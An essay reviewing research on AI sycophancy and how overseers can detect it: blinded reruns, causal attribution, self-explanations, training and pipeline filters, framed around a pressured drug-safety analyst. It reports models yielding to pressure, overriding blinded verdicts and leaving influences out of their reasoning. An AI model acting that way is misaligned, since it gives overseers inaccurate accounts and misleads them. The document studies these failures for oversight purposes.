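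The overseer has to decide what counts as evidence and what counts as pressure before seeing the results. An experienced manager's remark that a batch looks fine could reasonably count as either, and an overseer who had already seen the analyst's answer might choose the category that made the answer look right.

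## Can a blinded copy show why one particular answer changed?

BeliefScope and similar experiments measure average tendencies, but the drug company's overseer has to explain why the analyst switched from "probably contaminated" to "probably fine" in this one case. An analyst that rarely gives way to pressure could still have done so this time.

A fingerprint examiner can't forget a confession, but the overseer can make a blinded copy of an AI analyst by starting a fresh run of the same model on the same material without the manager's message.

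### Asking a model to forget

Telling the original analyst to disregard the message would be simpler. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of instruction on GPT-4.1 and on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions gave the person's race and gender, while the blinded version left both out and called the person "they".

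The researchers compared answers in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes". A logit of 0 means a 50% chance of "yes", 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and their blinded answers.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
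| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted version, in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blinded answers. Asking GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender moved it furthest. A gap of 3.85 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 47, and a gap of 9.24 by about 10,000. Redaction inside the conversation also failed, even though the model was given a redacted version of the case and told to imagine it had never seen the unredacted one.

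A large gap in logits doesn't always change the decision. An answer that falls from 8 logits to 4.15 still has a 98.4% chance of "yes", down from 99.97%. Some of the gap may also come from the blinded text's different pronouns and slightly different wording rather than from race or gender, and the paper doesn't measure how far a harmless rewording would move the answer. The instructions reduced the differences between demographic groups, but they didn't recover the answer the model would have given without the information, which is what an overseer needs to know.

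Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found a similar problem with forecasts. They told nine models, including GPT-5.1, to use only knowledge from before 2023, then asked about later events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between these questions and questions about events after training. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned a forbidden fact, so reading it would not have revealed the leak. A blinded copy can't solve this version of the problem, because the knowledge is in the model's weights, which every copy shares.

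Newer models may be better at setting information aside. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, asked models to play characters who couldn't hear or see everything in a scene. Five of six proprietary models rarely used information their character shouldn't have, although changing the format raised the rate by 13 and 21 percentage points in two of them. Withholding the information from the models prevented this. *SWAY* (2026) reports that sycophancy fell significantly when a prompt with ten worked examples had models work through what they would answer under the opposite assumption. A good prompt might therefore get a model to set information aside, but the overseer would still need a blinded copy to check that it had.

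### Showing the model its blinded answer

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The models didn't always use it, and sometimes left in a "he" or "she" that revealed the person's gender. The researchers therefore supplied properly blinded answers themselves. Both models mostly adopted these, ended up closer to their blinded answers than under any of the instructions alone, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

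A second experiment applied the same idea to sycophancy. It used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning up after dinner, and gave both sides' full accounts of each. The researchers varied which account the user called "my side" and which account came first. GPT-4.1 supported a position by 9.34 logits more when it was the user's than when it was the other party's. Telling the model not to be sycophantic changed this difference to −5.94 logits, a bias against the user.

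In the blinded version, the parties were labelled with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 adopted its blinded copy's verdict 79% of the time overall, with a rate of 83% when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Some sycophancy therefore remained, though much less than with instructions alone.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they had the blinded verdict and overrode it. That seems too strong, because a model that leans towards the user for any reason will reject unfavourable verdicts more often than favourable ones, and a difference of 7 points doesn't show that it knew it was doing so. Either way, the overseer should read the blinded copy's answer directly rather than let the analyst decide how to use it.

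### Rerunning the batch

Suppose the manager's message contained the calibration log and an appeal to rank: "I have run this plant for twenty years and this batch is fine." The overseer starts 40 new runs from the point where the analyst had reported contamination. Twenty receive the message, and the other twenty receive only a request to file the final report, because the analyst needs a prompt to answer again.

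The conclusion reverses in 14 of the 20 runs with the message and in 2 of the 20 without it. If the message had no effect, a difference this large would occur about once in 4,000 tries. Noise would have produced about two of the 14 reversals anyway, so the message accounts for roughly the other 12:

(0.70 − 0.10) / 0.70 ≈ 0.86

This is an estimate of the probability of necessity, which is the term Tian and Pearl (2013) use in *Probabilities of Causation* for the probability that an event would not have happened without a particular cause, given that both occurred. They prove that the formula gives a minimum, so the true figure could be higher than 86%, because the message might also have prevented a few reversals that would otherwise have happened. The proof requires that nothing else differ systematically between the two sets of runs, which the overseer can arrange.

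In *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025) distinguish the usual experimental question of whether a drug raises the risk of diabetes from the question of whether it caused the diabetes Alice already has. Asking why one particular answer changed is a question of the second kind. A US court has required proof that an exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease before blaming the exposure for one person's illness, because doubling implies a probability of necessity of at least 50%. In the batch test, the message multiplied the rate of reversal by seven.

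With twenty runs of each kind, the true figure behind the 86% estimate could be anywhere from about 45% to 96%, so the overseer can't quite rule out that noise was more likely than not the cause of this particular reversal. With 100 runs of each kind and the same rates, the range would narrow to between 74% and 92%.

The test also can't show whether the message justified the reversals. If the message had contained only the log, 14 reversals would be too few, because the log should lower the probability of contamination to 29% and a consistent analyst would reverse every time. The same number would be worrying if the message had contained only the appeal to rank. A forged log could also produce as many reversals as a real one.

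### Removing one part at a time

To find out which part of the message mattered, the overseer can run more copies, some with the log but not the appeal and others with the appeal but not the log. Here are four results they might get, in reversals out of 20.

| What happened | Neither | Log only | Appeal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log did most of the work | 2 | 13 | 3 | 14 |
| The appeal did most of the work | 2 | 3 | 13 | 14 |
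| The analyst needed both | 2 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Either was enough | 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The first result is reassuring, but the second is not. In the third, dropping the appeal cuts the reversals from 14 to 3. The analyst appears to have given in to rank, but it may have accepted the log only because someone who knew the plant had vouched for it, which could be reasonable if the log didn't show where it came from. The overseer could test this by replacing the appeal with a plain statement of who exported the log and when.

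The fourth result is the easiest to miss because an overseer who starts with the full message and removes each part separately sees no change either time, and might conclude that neither part mattered. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing any one agent makes no difference because its clone does the same work.

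A common remedy is the Shapley value, which *TracLLM* (2025) describes as a way to find which texts in a long context produced an answer. A part's Shapley value is the change from adding it, averaged over the possible orders of adding the parts. In the third result, adding the log first produces 1 extra reversal and adding it second produces 11, for an average of 6. In the fourth, the figures are 12 and 0, which also average 6. The appeal scores 6 in both results too. Because the scores are identical for two opposite situations, and BeliefScope's averages would hide the difference in the same way, the overseer should look at all four counts.

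A part that made no difference this time can still matter later. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, give the example of an email agent whose context contains a trusted directory entry and an outdated address. The outdated address may have no effect while the directory entry is there, but determine the recipient once the entry is missing. In 2.4% of their comparisons, agents chose correctly with the full context, wrongly after the researchers removed a piece of valid evidence, and correctly again after they also removed the unauthorised material. Likewise, an analyst that follows the log today might follow the manager's rank when there is no log.

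Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Liao and colleagues divided each task's context into eight parts, which gives 256 combinations, so running each one 20 times would take 5,120 runs for one batch. In practice, an overseer would probably test only the two or three parts they suspect, both separately and together.

Some parts are also hard to remove cleanly. If the manager wrote "as the attached log shows", deleting the log leaves a reference to a missing attachment, and the analyst may react to that. If the analyst opens files and runs tools, a complete rerun may take different steps for unrelated reasons. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) deals with this by keeping everything before the decision fixed and changing only what the agent sees at that point.

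### Asking the model why

Asking the analyst why it changed its conclusion takes one message instead of dozens of runs. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested how reliable such explanations are. They gave eleven frontier models 1,708 factual questions, each with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to finish by naming any supplied information their answer depended on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer but gave it in at most one of four reruns without the suggestion.

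When a suggestion had influenced an answer, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the influence 10% of the time and GPT-6.1-sol 17% of the time. GPT-5.5 reported it 55% of the time, but it also reported being influenced by 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

The overseer only needs an explanation when the analyst ends up agreeing with the manager, and agreement makes explanations harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini credited users much more freely than the other nine models. When the user's suggestion was correct, those nine together credited 13% of the suggestions that had changed their answer and 5% of those they would have agreed with anyway. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.6 for an admission of influence and about 0.92 for silence. If the overseer is initially 50% sure that the message caused the reversal, an admission raises this to 72%, while silence lowers it only to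 48%.

Models are also unreliable at predicting what a rerun would show. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both said that a short misleading addition to an arithmetic problem would not change their answer. The addition changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

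The reasoning that many models write out before answering can reveal more than the answer itself. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of the reasoning acknowledged a planted hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. It also cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models disclosed some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. Keyword counts can mislead in both directions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer without having relied on it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint.

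Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence also depends on how the influence arrives. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models with information about a user's preferences. When the answers followed those preferences, all 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they were tailoring the answer if the information came from a tool rather than the user's message. They were also less likely to do so if they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure. An analyst that picks up the manager's wishes from an email thread in the batch folder may therefore be less likely to mention them in its reasoning than one that receives a direct plea.

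Across eleven models, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found no correlation between how much the models needed written reasoning to act on a cue and how often they disclosed it. Needing written reasoning may therefore not stop a model from hiding an influence. Even if it did, that would offer little protection against the manager, since agreeing with someone takes no calculation.

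Training can improve the explanations. Zhou and colleagues used the results of reruns to teach Qwen3-8B when to say that a suggestion had influenced its answer. Its accuracy, averaged over influential and non-influential suggestions, rose from 49%, about chance, to 86%. For high-stakes settings, Zhou and colleagues still advise using such statements to supplement reruns, not replace them.

An overseer can still use an explanation to decide what to test first. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator propose causes for odd behaviour and then test them by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. The investigator suspected the names "max" and "min" in the code, and when it changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. A full investigation cost one or two dollars.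 Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effect of each edit and don't treat even these explanations as established, because many probably miss part of the cause. If the drug analyst says it changed its answer because of the log, the overseer can remove the log, keep the appeal to rank, and count how often the answer still changes.

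## Can a model be trained to resist pressure and still accept evidence?

An AI analyst that never changed its answer would resist the plant manager's pleas, but it would also ignore the calibration log. Training data in which the user is always wrong can teach a model to behave this way. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which a simulated user offered models the right answer to 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on ordinary anti-sycophancy data accepted the correction 27.4% to 46.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% to 79.6% for models trained with the paper's own method.

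However, the simulated user gave no reasons and added "I am not sure", so a model that rejected the suggestion may have been behaving sensibly, even though the suggestion was right. A better test would give the model evidence for the suggestion.

### Training against pressure alone

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then received a follow-up message. The pressure message contained a wrong answer and the question "Are you sure?" The evidence message was a reference note supporting the right answer, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. The yielding rate is the share of right answers that became wrong under pressure, and the updating rate is the share of wrong answers that became right after the note.

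Before extra training, Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure 70.5% of the time and updated on evidence 60.7% of the time, averaged over four sets of questions. Qwen3-8B yielded far less (17.1%) but updated almost as often (53.7%), so a model can resist pressure and still accept evidence. All four models also made less use of the same note when it was presented as the user's own opinion, which a tendency to please the user would not explain.

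The researchers then tried preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to prefer the better one. Some versions learned only to keep right answers under pressure, while others also learned to correct wrong answers when given evidence. The table shows how Llama-3.1's rates changed, in percentage points.

| Questions | Pressure training only: yielding | Pressure training only: updating | Both kinds: yielding | Both kinds: updating |
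|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| True-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths problems (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

The true-or-false claims show the trade-off most clearly. Pressure training cut yielding by about 33 percentage points, but it also cut updating by 53.7 points with the plain note and by 48.9 points when the user presented the note as an opinion. Llama-3.1 initially got about 63% of these claims right. If every right answer were followed by pressure and every wrong answer by the plain note, the training would preserve about 21 right answers per 100 claims but prevent about 20 corrections. It also made the model's first answers 7.1 points less accurate.

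However, some of the updating lost after training may not have been a response to evidence. Before training, the model switched 91% of its right answers to these claims under pressure and 80% of its wrong answers after seeing the note. Any change to a wrong true-or-false answer corrects it, so a model that switched after every follow-up would score well on updating. An irrelevant note would have been a useful control.

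Pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and updating got worse in nine of those 12. But Ma and colleagues count any decline as a trade-off. Llama-3.1 on TruthfulQA is one of the nine because updating fell by 3 points, or about two questions, with one version of the note. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which yielded more after the training than before. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gave similar results, with a trade-off in nine of the 13 combinations where yielding fell.

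Training on both kinds of example did better. In nine of the 16 combinations, yielding fell and updating improved with both versions of the note. Ma and colleagues rightly stress that a trade-off can persist even then, but in one of the other seven combinations the only decline was half a point. Much of the trade-off seems to come from training a model only to resist pressure or only to accept evidence.

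The researchers also tried steering, which leaves the model's weights alone and adds a fixed set of numbers to its internal state as it answers. They counted a setting as a success if yielding did not rise and updating improved with both versions of the note. Five of 36 settings succeeded, or ten after the researchers adjusted the steering to separate resistance from updating. This is weak evidence, because the test had only about 120 questions and some of the successes depended on a single question.

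### Approval or too much weight?

Shapira and colleagues think the trade-off arises because sycophancy is ordinary belief updating that gives too much weight to the user's word. The more common view is that sycophancy comes from seeking approval. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, analyses how such training can make a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

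The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the model is seeking approval, a claim should have the most influence when it comes from the user and the user will see the answer. If the model is giving information too much weight, a source that seems more reliable than the user should have more influence, and it shouldn't matter who will see the answer.

Shapira and colleagues' results mostly fit the second account. The four models they tested (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6) followed credible sources more often than they followed the user, and a higher stated accuracy made a source more persuasive. When a professor endorsed one wrong answer and the user another, models that changed their answer chose the professor's more often than the user's.

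Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference to the influence of the user's claim either. The models had noticed this instruction, which the researchers checked with comprehension questions and with a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the response.

These results count against the idea that models work out what will please the user each time they answer, but they don't rule out training for approval as a cause of sycophancy. In both versions of the audience test, the prompt also said that only factual correctness would affect the score, so flattery could not raise it. And if approval training had taught a model to give users too much weight, it could keep doing so when no user was watching.

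*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of the behaviour by comparing base models, which have learned only to predict text, with the assistants that developers made from them. The base models already gave a professor's claim more weight than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons, repeated on five pairs of models and four sets of questions, the same message was stronger for both the base model and the assistant in 196 of 200 cases. So models learn to weigh sources before anyone trains them to be agreeable, as the updating account suggests.

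Giving way in conversation, by contrast, does come from later training, though not necessarily from training on people's preferences. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, and every assistant gave up right answers more often than its base model did. Even on the fifth of questions where they had been surest, the assistants gave up between 6% and 52% of their right answers. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency to give way was strongest after fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training then reduced it.

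In one of Yao and colleagues' controls, merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", moved the models at least half as far towards it as a professor's endorsement did. Neither account easily explains this, because a mention provides no evidence and gives the model nobody to please. Some of what looks like excessive trust in the manager may therefore just be the effect of reading the word "clean".

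### Is Opus 5 resistant or stubborn?

Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's odds of following a credible source were about 14 times its odds of following the user, while for Opus 5 they were only 1.4 times as high. Sonnet 5 is much easier for a user to mislead, but it also distinguishes more sharply between a user and a credible source.

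These results don't show that Opus 5 would ignore a calibration log. In most of the prompts, the credible source appeared only as a one-sentence claim, such as that a standard textbook gives the answer as B. A careful analyst might discount that claim but accept the textbook page if it could read it. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they had no room to work out whether the source was right.

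Opus 5 may also just hold its answers more firmly. Yao and colleagues measured how far ahead a model's preferred answer is before anyone makes a suggestion, and how much of that lead the suggestion removes. A model changes its answer only if the suggestion removes the whole lead. Turning base models into assistants multiplied the typical lead by a factor of two to twenty, so they changed their answers less often even when a suggestion moved them just as far. The larger lead also made their wrong answers harder to correct. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, the model started with a wrong answer on half of the questions, and firmness doesn't help on those.

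Instructions can have a similar effect. Shapira and colleagues tried two system prompts that warned models against agreeing with the user too readily. Neither prompt mentioned other sources, but models that followed the user less also tended to follow credible sources less (the correlation between the two declines was 0.87 for the frontier models). *SWAY* reports that an instruction not to be sycophantic made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree with users more, but made Llama more sycophantic.

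### Shared parts inside the model

If the same parts of a model support both sycophancy and useful updating, reducing sycophancy could easily damage useful updating. Shapira and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which each have billions of weights. They estimated how much each weight contributed to sycophantic answers, excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set the 1,000 strongest remaining contributors to zero.

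The targeted removal cut the rate at which Llama gave in from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with the same kinds of user message. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. The targeted removal left general abilities mostly intact, including the ability to learn an invented labelling scheme from examples, so it hadn't made the models ignore their context altogether.

But it did weaken useful updating. In Llama, the pull of a user's wrong answer, measured in log-odds, fell by 35%, while the pull of a reliable source's correct answer fell by 53%. The result was better in Qwen, where they fell by 42% and 25%. The researchers left examples of useful updating out of the procedure to see whether such updating would weaken. Like pressure training on its own, the experiment shows the danger of targeting only sycophancy, but it doesn't show that a method designed to preserve updating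 would fail.

The researchers also selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. Of the 1,000 weights chosen this way, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also on the sycophancy list. When the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, the new list overlapped with the original by 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen. A list based on recalling facts overlapped with it by about 1%. So the two behaviours share a considerable number of weights, but many of the weights that reliably appear on the sycophancy list are missing from the reliable-source list. Removing only those weights would be an obvious next experiment.

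Ma and colleagues found more overlap among neurons, the units that the weights connect. Of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding on TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 were also among the 50 most involved in updating. However, they made both lists by comparing the model's state before and after a follow-up message, so neurons that respond to any follow-up, or that help choose between the two answers, would appear on both.

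They also found that pressure and evidence shifted the models' internal states in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives reason to doubt this kind of measurement. Lee found a similarity of 0.785 between two such directions, but still got values from 0.6 to 0.9 after shuffling the labels, which should have destroyed any real relationship. Lee withdrew the measurement.

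### Room to think

Lee's replacement test suggests that the link between yielding and self-correction depends on how much a model can write before it answers. After small open models answered multiple-choice questions, a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to predict which wrong answers they would correct, then used it to predict which right answers they would abandon. When replies were cut short, the classifier helped with this second prediction, even after Lee accounted for the models' confidence. When the models could write up to 1,024 tokens, it didn't help.

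The models' answers changed too. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers on a general knowledge test and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. On a science test, the longer limit raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 21.3% to 49.6% without increasing the share of right answers it abandoned.

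This weakens the case for an unavoidable trade-off, because some of the best evidence for it comes from models that had to answer immediately. Shapira and colleagues asked for a single letter, and Yao and colleagues read each model's preference at the first word of its answer. Lee's own steering experiments also show a strong trade-off. One setting eliminated yielding in Qwen3-4B but cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, though the model had no room to reason in that test either. However, Lee's user offered no evidence, so the experiment shows that models can find their own mistakes when prompted, but not that they can weigh someone else's log.

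### Rewarding two things separately

Mohsin and colleagues tried to train resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence together, with a separate reward for each. They define pressure independence as giving the same answers on the same evidence, with or without pressure, and evidence responsiveness as giving different answers when the evidence supports opposite conclusions. A stubborn model can be pressure-independent but unresponsive to evidence, while a model that follows the evidence until someone invokes their authority may be responsive but isn't pressure-independent.

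They argue that ordinary preference training does not separate these failures because it gives each answer a single score, and an agreeable answer can score well whether the model gave in to pressure or never read the evidence. So they built a reward from five parts. One favours answers that stay close to the model's answer on the same evidence without pressure. Two favour answers that follow the evidence, one of them only when the evidence contradicts the user. The fourth penalises hedging and agreement with the user, and the fifth rewards accuracy in maths and physics.

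The first part of the reward compares the analyst's answer with the one it gives after seeing the same evidence without pressure. Suppose the analyst reads the calibration log and, with no pressure, says the batch is probably fine. If the manager then insists that it is contaminated, the reward favours an answer close to "probably fine". Because that answer already takes the log into account, the reward doesn't encourage the analyst to cling to the opinion it held before reading it. The training examples also pair each user opinion with evidence for it and evidence against it, so a model can't do well by always agreeing or always disagreeing.

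Mohsin and colleagues give two main reasons to think that resisting pressure and accepting evidence are separable abilities. First, training improved most of their measures across seven models. Second, when they removed one part of the reward at a time from Llama-3.1's training, it was mostly the matching measure that got worse. Removing the reward for resisting pressure raised drift under pressure from 0.03 to 0.15 but barely changed the separation between answers to opposite evidence (0.42 to 0.41). Removing the reward for following contradictory evidence reduced that separation to 0.24 and hardly changed drift.

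That is what one would expect if the abilities were separable, but the test is partly circular. A small model that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another produces both the rewards and most of the measurements. Each measurement also resembles one part of the reward, so removing that part would tend to lower the matching score even if the scores captured behaviour poorly. Some of the numbers also look wrong. The paper defines the separation score as an average of probabilities, which cannot be negative, but reports a value of −0.78 at one stage of training.

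The models also had little room to become more resistant on the researchers' own test questions, because they already kept their position under pressure about 95% of the time before training. An outside benchmark gives better evidence of resistance. The five models tested on it were misled by a user's hint at a wrong answer 15 to 17 points less often after training, although they had not trained on such hints. But this benchmark doesn't test whether the models still accept good evidence.

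The definition of responsiveness is also weak, because it requires only that the answers differ. Under a literal reading, an analyst that lowered its estimate of contamination from 80% to 79% after reading the log would qualify, just like one that lowered it to 29%. The penalty for agreeing with the user applies even when the evidence supports the user, so it could teach an analyst to avoid calling a batch clean once the manager has said it is.

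The basic idea still looks sound in light of the results of Ma and colleagues. Their models usually improved at both resisting pressure and updating on evidence when the training covered both, and often got worse at updating when it covered only pressure. Shared neurons or weights make it risky to train only one of these abilities, but they don't rule out training both. However, none of these experiments shows that training can reliably make a model much more resistant to pressure without making it worse at updating, and the training experiments all used fairly small models.

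### When the manager contradicts the log

The hardest case for an analyst is a message that contains pressure for one conclusion and evidence for another. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the model's own answer, the user's claim and an accompanying passage all differ, so the final answer shows which one the model followed.

The method works without retraining the model. It first asks the model to pick out the words that apply pressure and the words that supply information. When the model answers, the method reduces its attention to the first group and increases its attention to the second. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B followed the user 6.0% of the time, down from 24.5%, and followed the passage 60.2% of the time, up from 50.5%. When the two conflicted, it followed the passage 58.2% of the time, up from 44.0%. Choosing the same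 number of words at random made the model worse on both counts, so the gain depended on telling pressure from information.

A system prompt that simply explains the difference between unsupported claims and contextual information can achieve some of this. In a version where the user's input and the passage came after the model's first answer, Qwen3.8-27B followed the passage in 61.3% of conflicts with this prompt, compared with 31.2% without it and 75.3% with the attention method. Telling a model what to trust seems to work better than only warning it about the user.

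However, the researchers had altered the passages to support false answers. A model scored well by replacing its own correct answer with the one in a short text, so the test measures obedience to documents as much as good judgement. An analyst that performed perfectly on it would accept the manager's forged log. The method also requires a clear distinction between pressure and information, and an experienced manager's opinion can be both.

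### What to ask of a "less sycophantic" model

Suppose a vendor tells the drug company that a new version of its analyst gives in to pressure 10% of the time instead of 40%. The overseer should ask for the updating rate of both versions, measured with real documents like the ones the analyst will see, not just a sentence saying that an expert disagrees. The vendor should also give the analyst an irrelevant document as a control, to show how often it changes its answer after any follow-up.

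The net effect depends on both rates and on how often each situation comes up. Suppose the old analyst gets 900 of 1,000 batches right. The manager pleads for a different answer on 200 of those, and sends good evidence on 50 of the 100 it got wrong. Reducing yielding from 40% to 10% saves 60 right answers. If updating also fell from 80% to 30%, the company would lose 25 corrections. The new version would get 35 more batches right overall, but it could still be worse for patients if many of the 25 were contaminated batches that the analyst had called clean.

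Lee gives a simple rule for the case where users challenge every answer without giving reasons. The challenges raise accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below

correction rate / (correction rate + abandonment rate)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or about 76%. The model started below that, at 66%, so being challenged improved its accuracy. An analyst that changed its answers at the same rates but was initially right about 95% of batches would lose almost 11 percentage points of accuracy. A vendor's results on difficult test questions may therefore not apply to a plant where most of the analyst's first answers are right.

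The test should let the analyst reason and use tools as it does at work, since a limit on reply length was enough to reverse Lee's results. It should also include pressure towards the right answer, because a test with only misleading users can favour a setting that makes the analyst less accurate when the user is right. When He and colleagues suppressed the user's words completely, Qwen3.5-9B followed misleading users only 1.9% of the time, but its accuracy when the user was right fell from 97.3% to 92.9%.

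Changes in probability are worth reporting along with changed answers. If the manager's plea lowers the analyst's confidence in contamination from 95% to 60%, the answer stays the same, but the plea has had a large effect. A vendor that reports only changed answers could make an analyst look more independent just by making it more confident.

The vendor would also need about 390 wrong first answers from each version of the analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the updating rate from 60% to 50%. Ma and colleagues got fewer than 80 such answers per model from TruthfulQA.

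Finally, the overseer should ask what kind of sycophancy the vendor measured. Removing the weights that Shapira and colleagues targeted made models less likely to accept a user's false claims, but didn't consistently make them less generous about the user's work. An analyst that has learned to stand by its contamination estimates might still tell the manager that a poor investigation report is excellent.

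## Which forensic safeguards fit an AI pipeline?

A forensic laboratory can't wipe an examiner's memory, so it has to decide in advance what the examiner sees. A company can restart an AI analyst whenever it likes, which makes some forensic safeguards much cheaper. Suppose the drug company builds this pipeline around its analyst:

1. A filter separates the records in the batch folder from opinions about them.
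2. A fresh run of the analyst reads the records and commits to a conclusion, a probability and a statement of what would change it.
3. Software reveals further material one item at a time and logs each change next to the item that caused it.
4. A different model checks the batch without seeing the analyst's answer.
5. The company mixes in batches whose true condition it already knows.

Researchers have tested versions of some of these steps separately, mostly on code, quiz questions and short messages. The full sequence is an analogy with forensic practice, and nobody appears to have tested it on an AI analyst.

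### Filtering the folder

The filter acts as the forensic case manager. Suppose the plant manager writes, "As the attached log shows, the instrument was faulty, and after twenty years here I can tell you this batch is fine. We launch on Monday." The filter passes on the log and turns the claim about the instrument into a question ("Was the instrument faulty during the test?"). It drops the launch date and holds the plant manager's opinion for later, since an experienced manager's view is weak evidence.

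The best evidence for turning claims into questions comes from *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study (Dubois, Ududec et al., 2026). The researchers wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded, and two models graded the responses for sycophancy. Responses to questions scored close to zero, while responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. Responses were also more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain.

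The researchers then had a separate model rewrite each statement as a question, so that the answering model never saw the original. On the scale of their statistical model, this reduced sycophancy about 2.7 times as much as telling the answering model not to be sycophantic, compared with about 1.6 times as much when the answering model did its own rewriting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary, published in April 2026, suggests that developers put a rewriting instruction in the system prompt. For the drug company, a separate rewriter looks better because it keeps the manager's opinion from reaching the analyst.

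These results don't show that rewriting makes answers more accurate, because the topics had no correct answers. Each conversation was also a single exchange. Part of the improvement is automatic, since a question states no opinion for the model to agree with. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could subtly change what the user meant. The filter might, for example, turn "the instrument was faulty on Tuesday" into a question about the instrument in general.

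Other work supports removing suspect text. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes System 2 Attention, an earlier method by Weston and Sukhbaatar in which a model first rewrites its input to remove opinions and irrelevant material, then answers from the new version. This worked better than answering directly on factual questions, maths problems and longer writing tasks. For code review, Liu and Gao report that in ALIBI, keeping unverifiable comments away from the model worked better than telling the model to distrust them. Alexopoulos and colleagues had fooled real review tools with persuasive descriptions, and these tools also recovered once the descriptions were removed.

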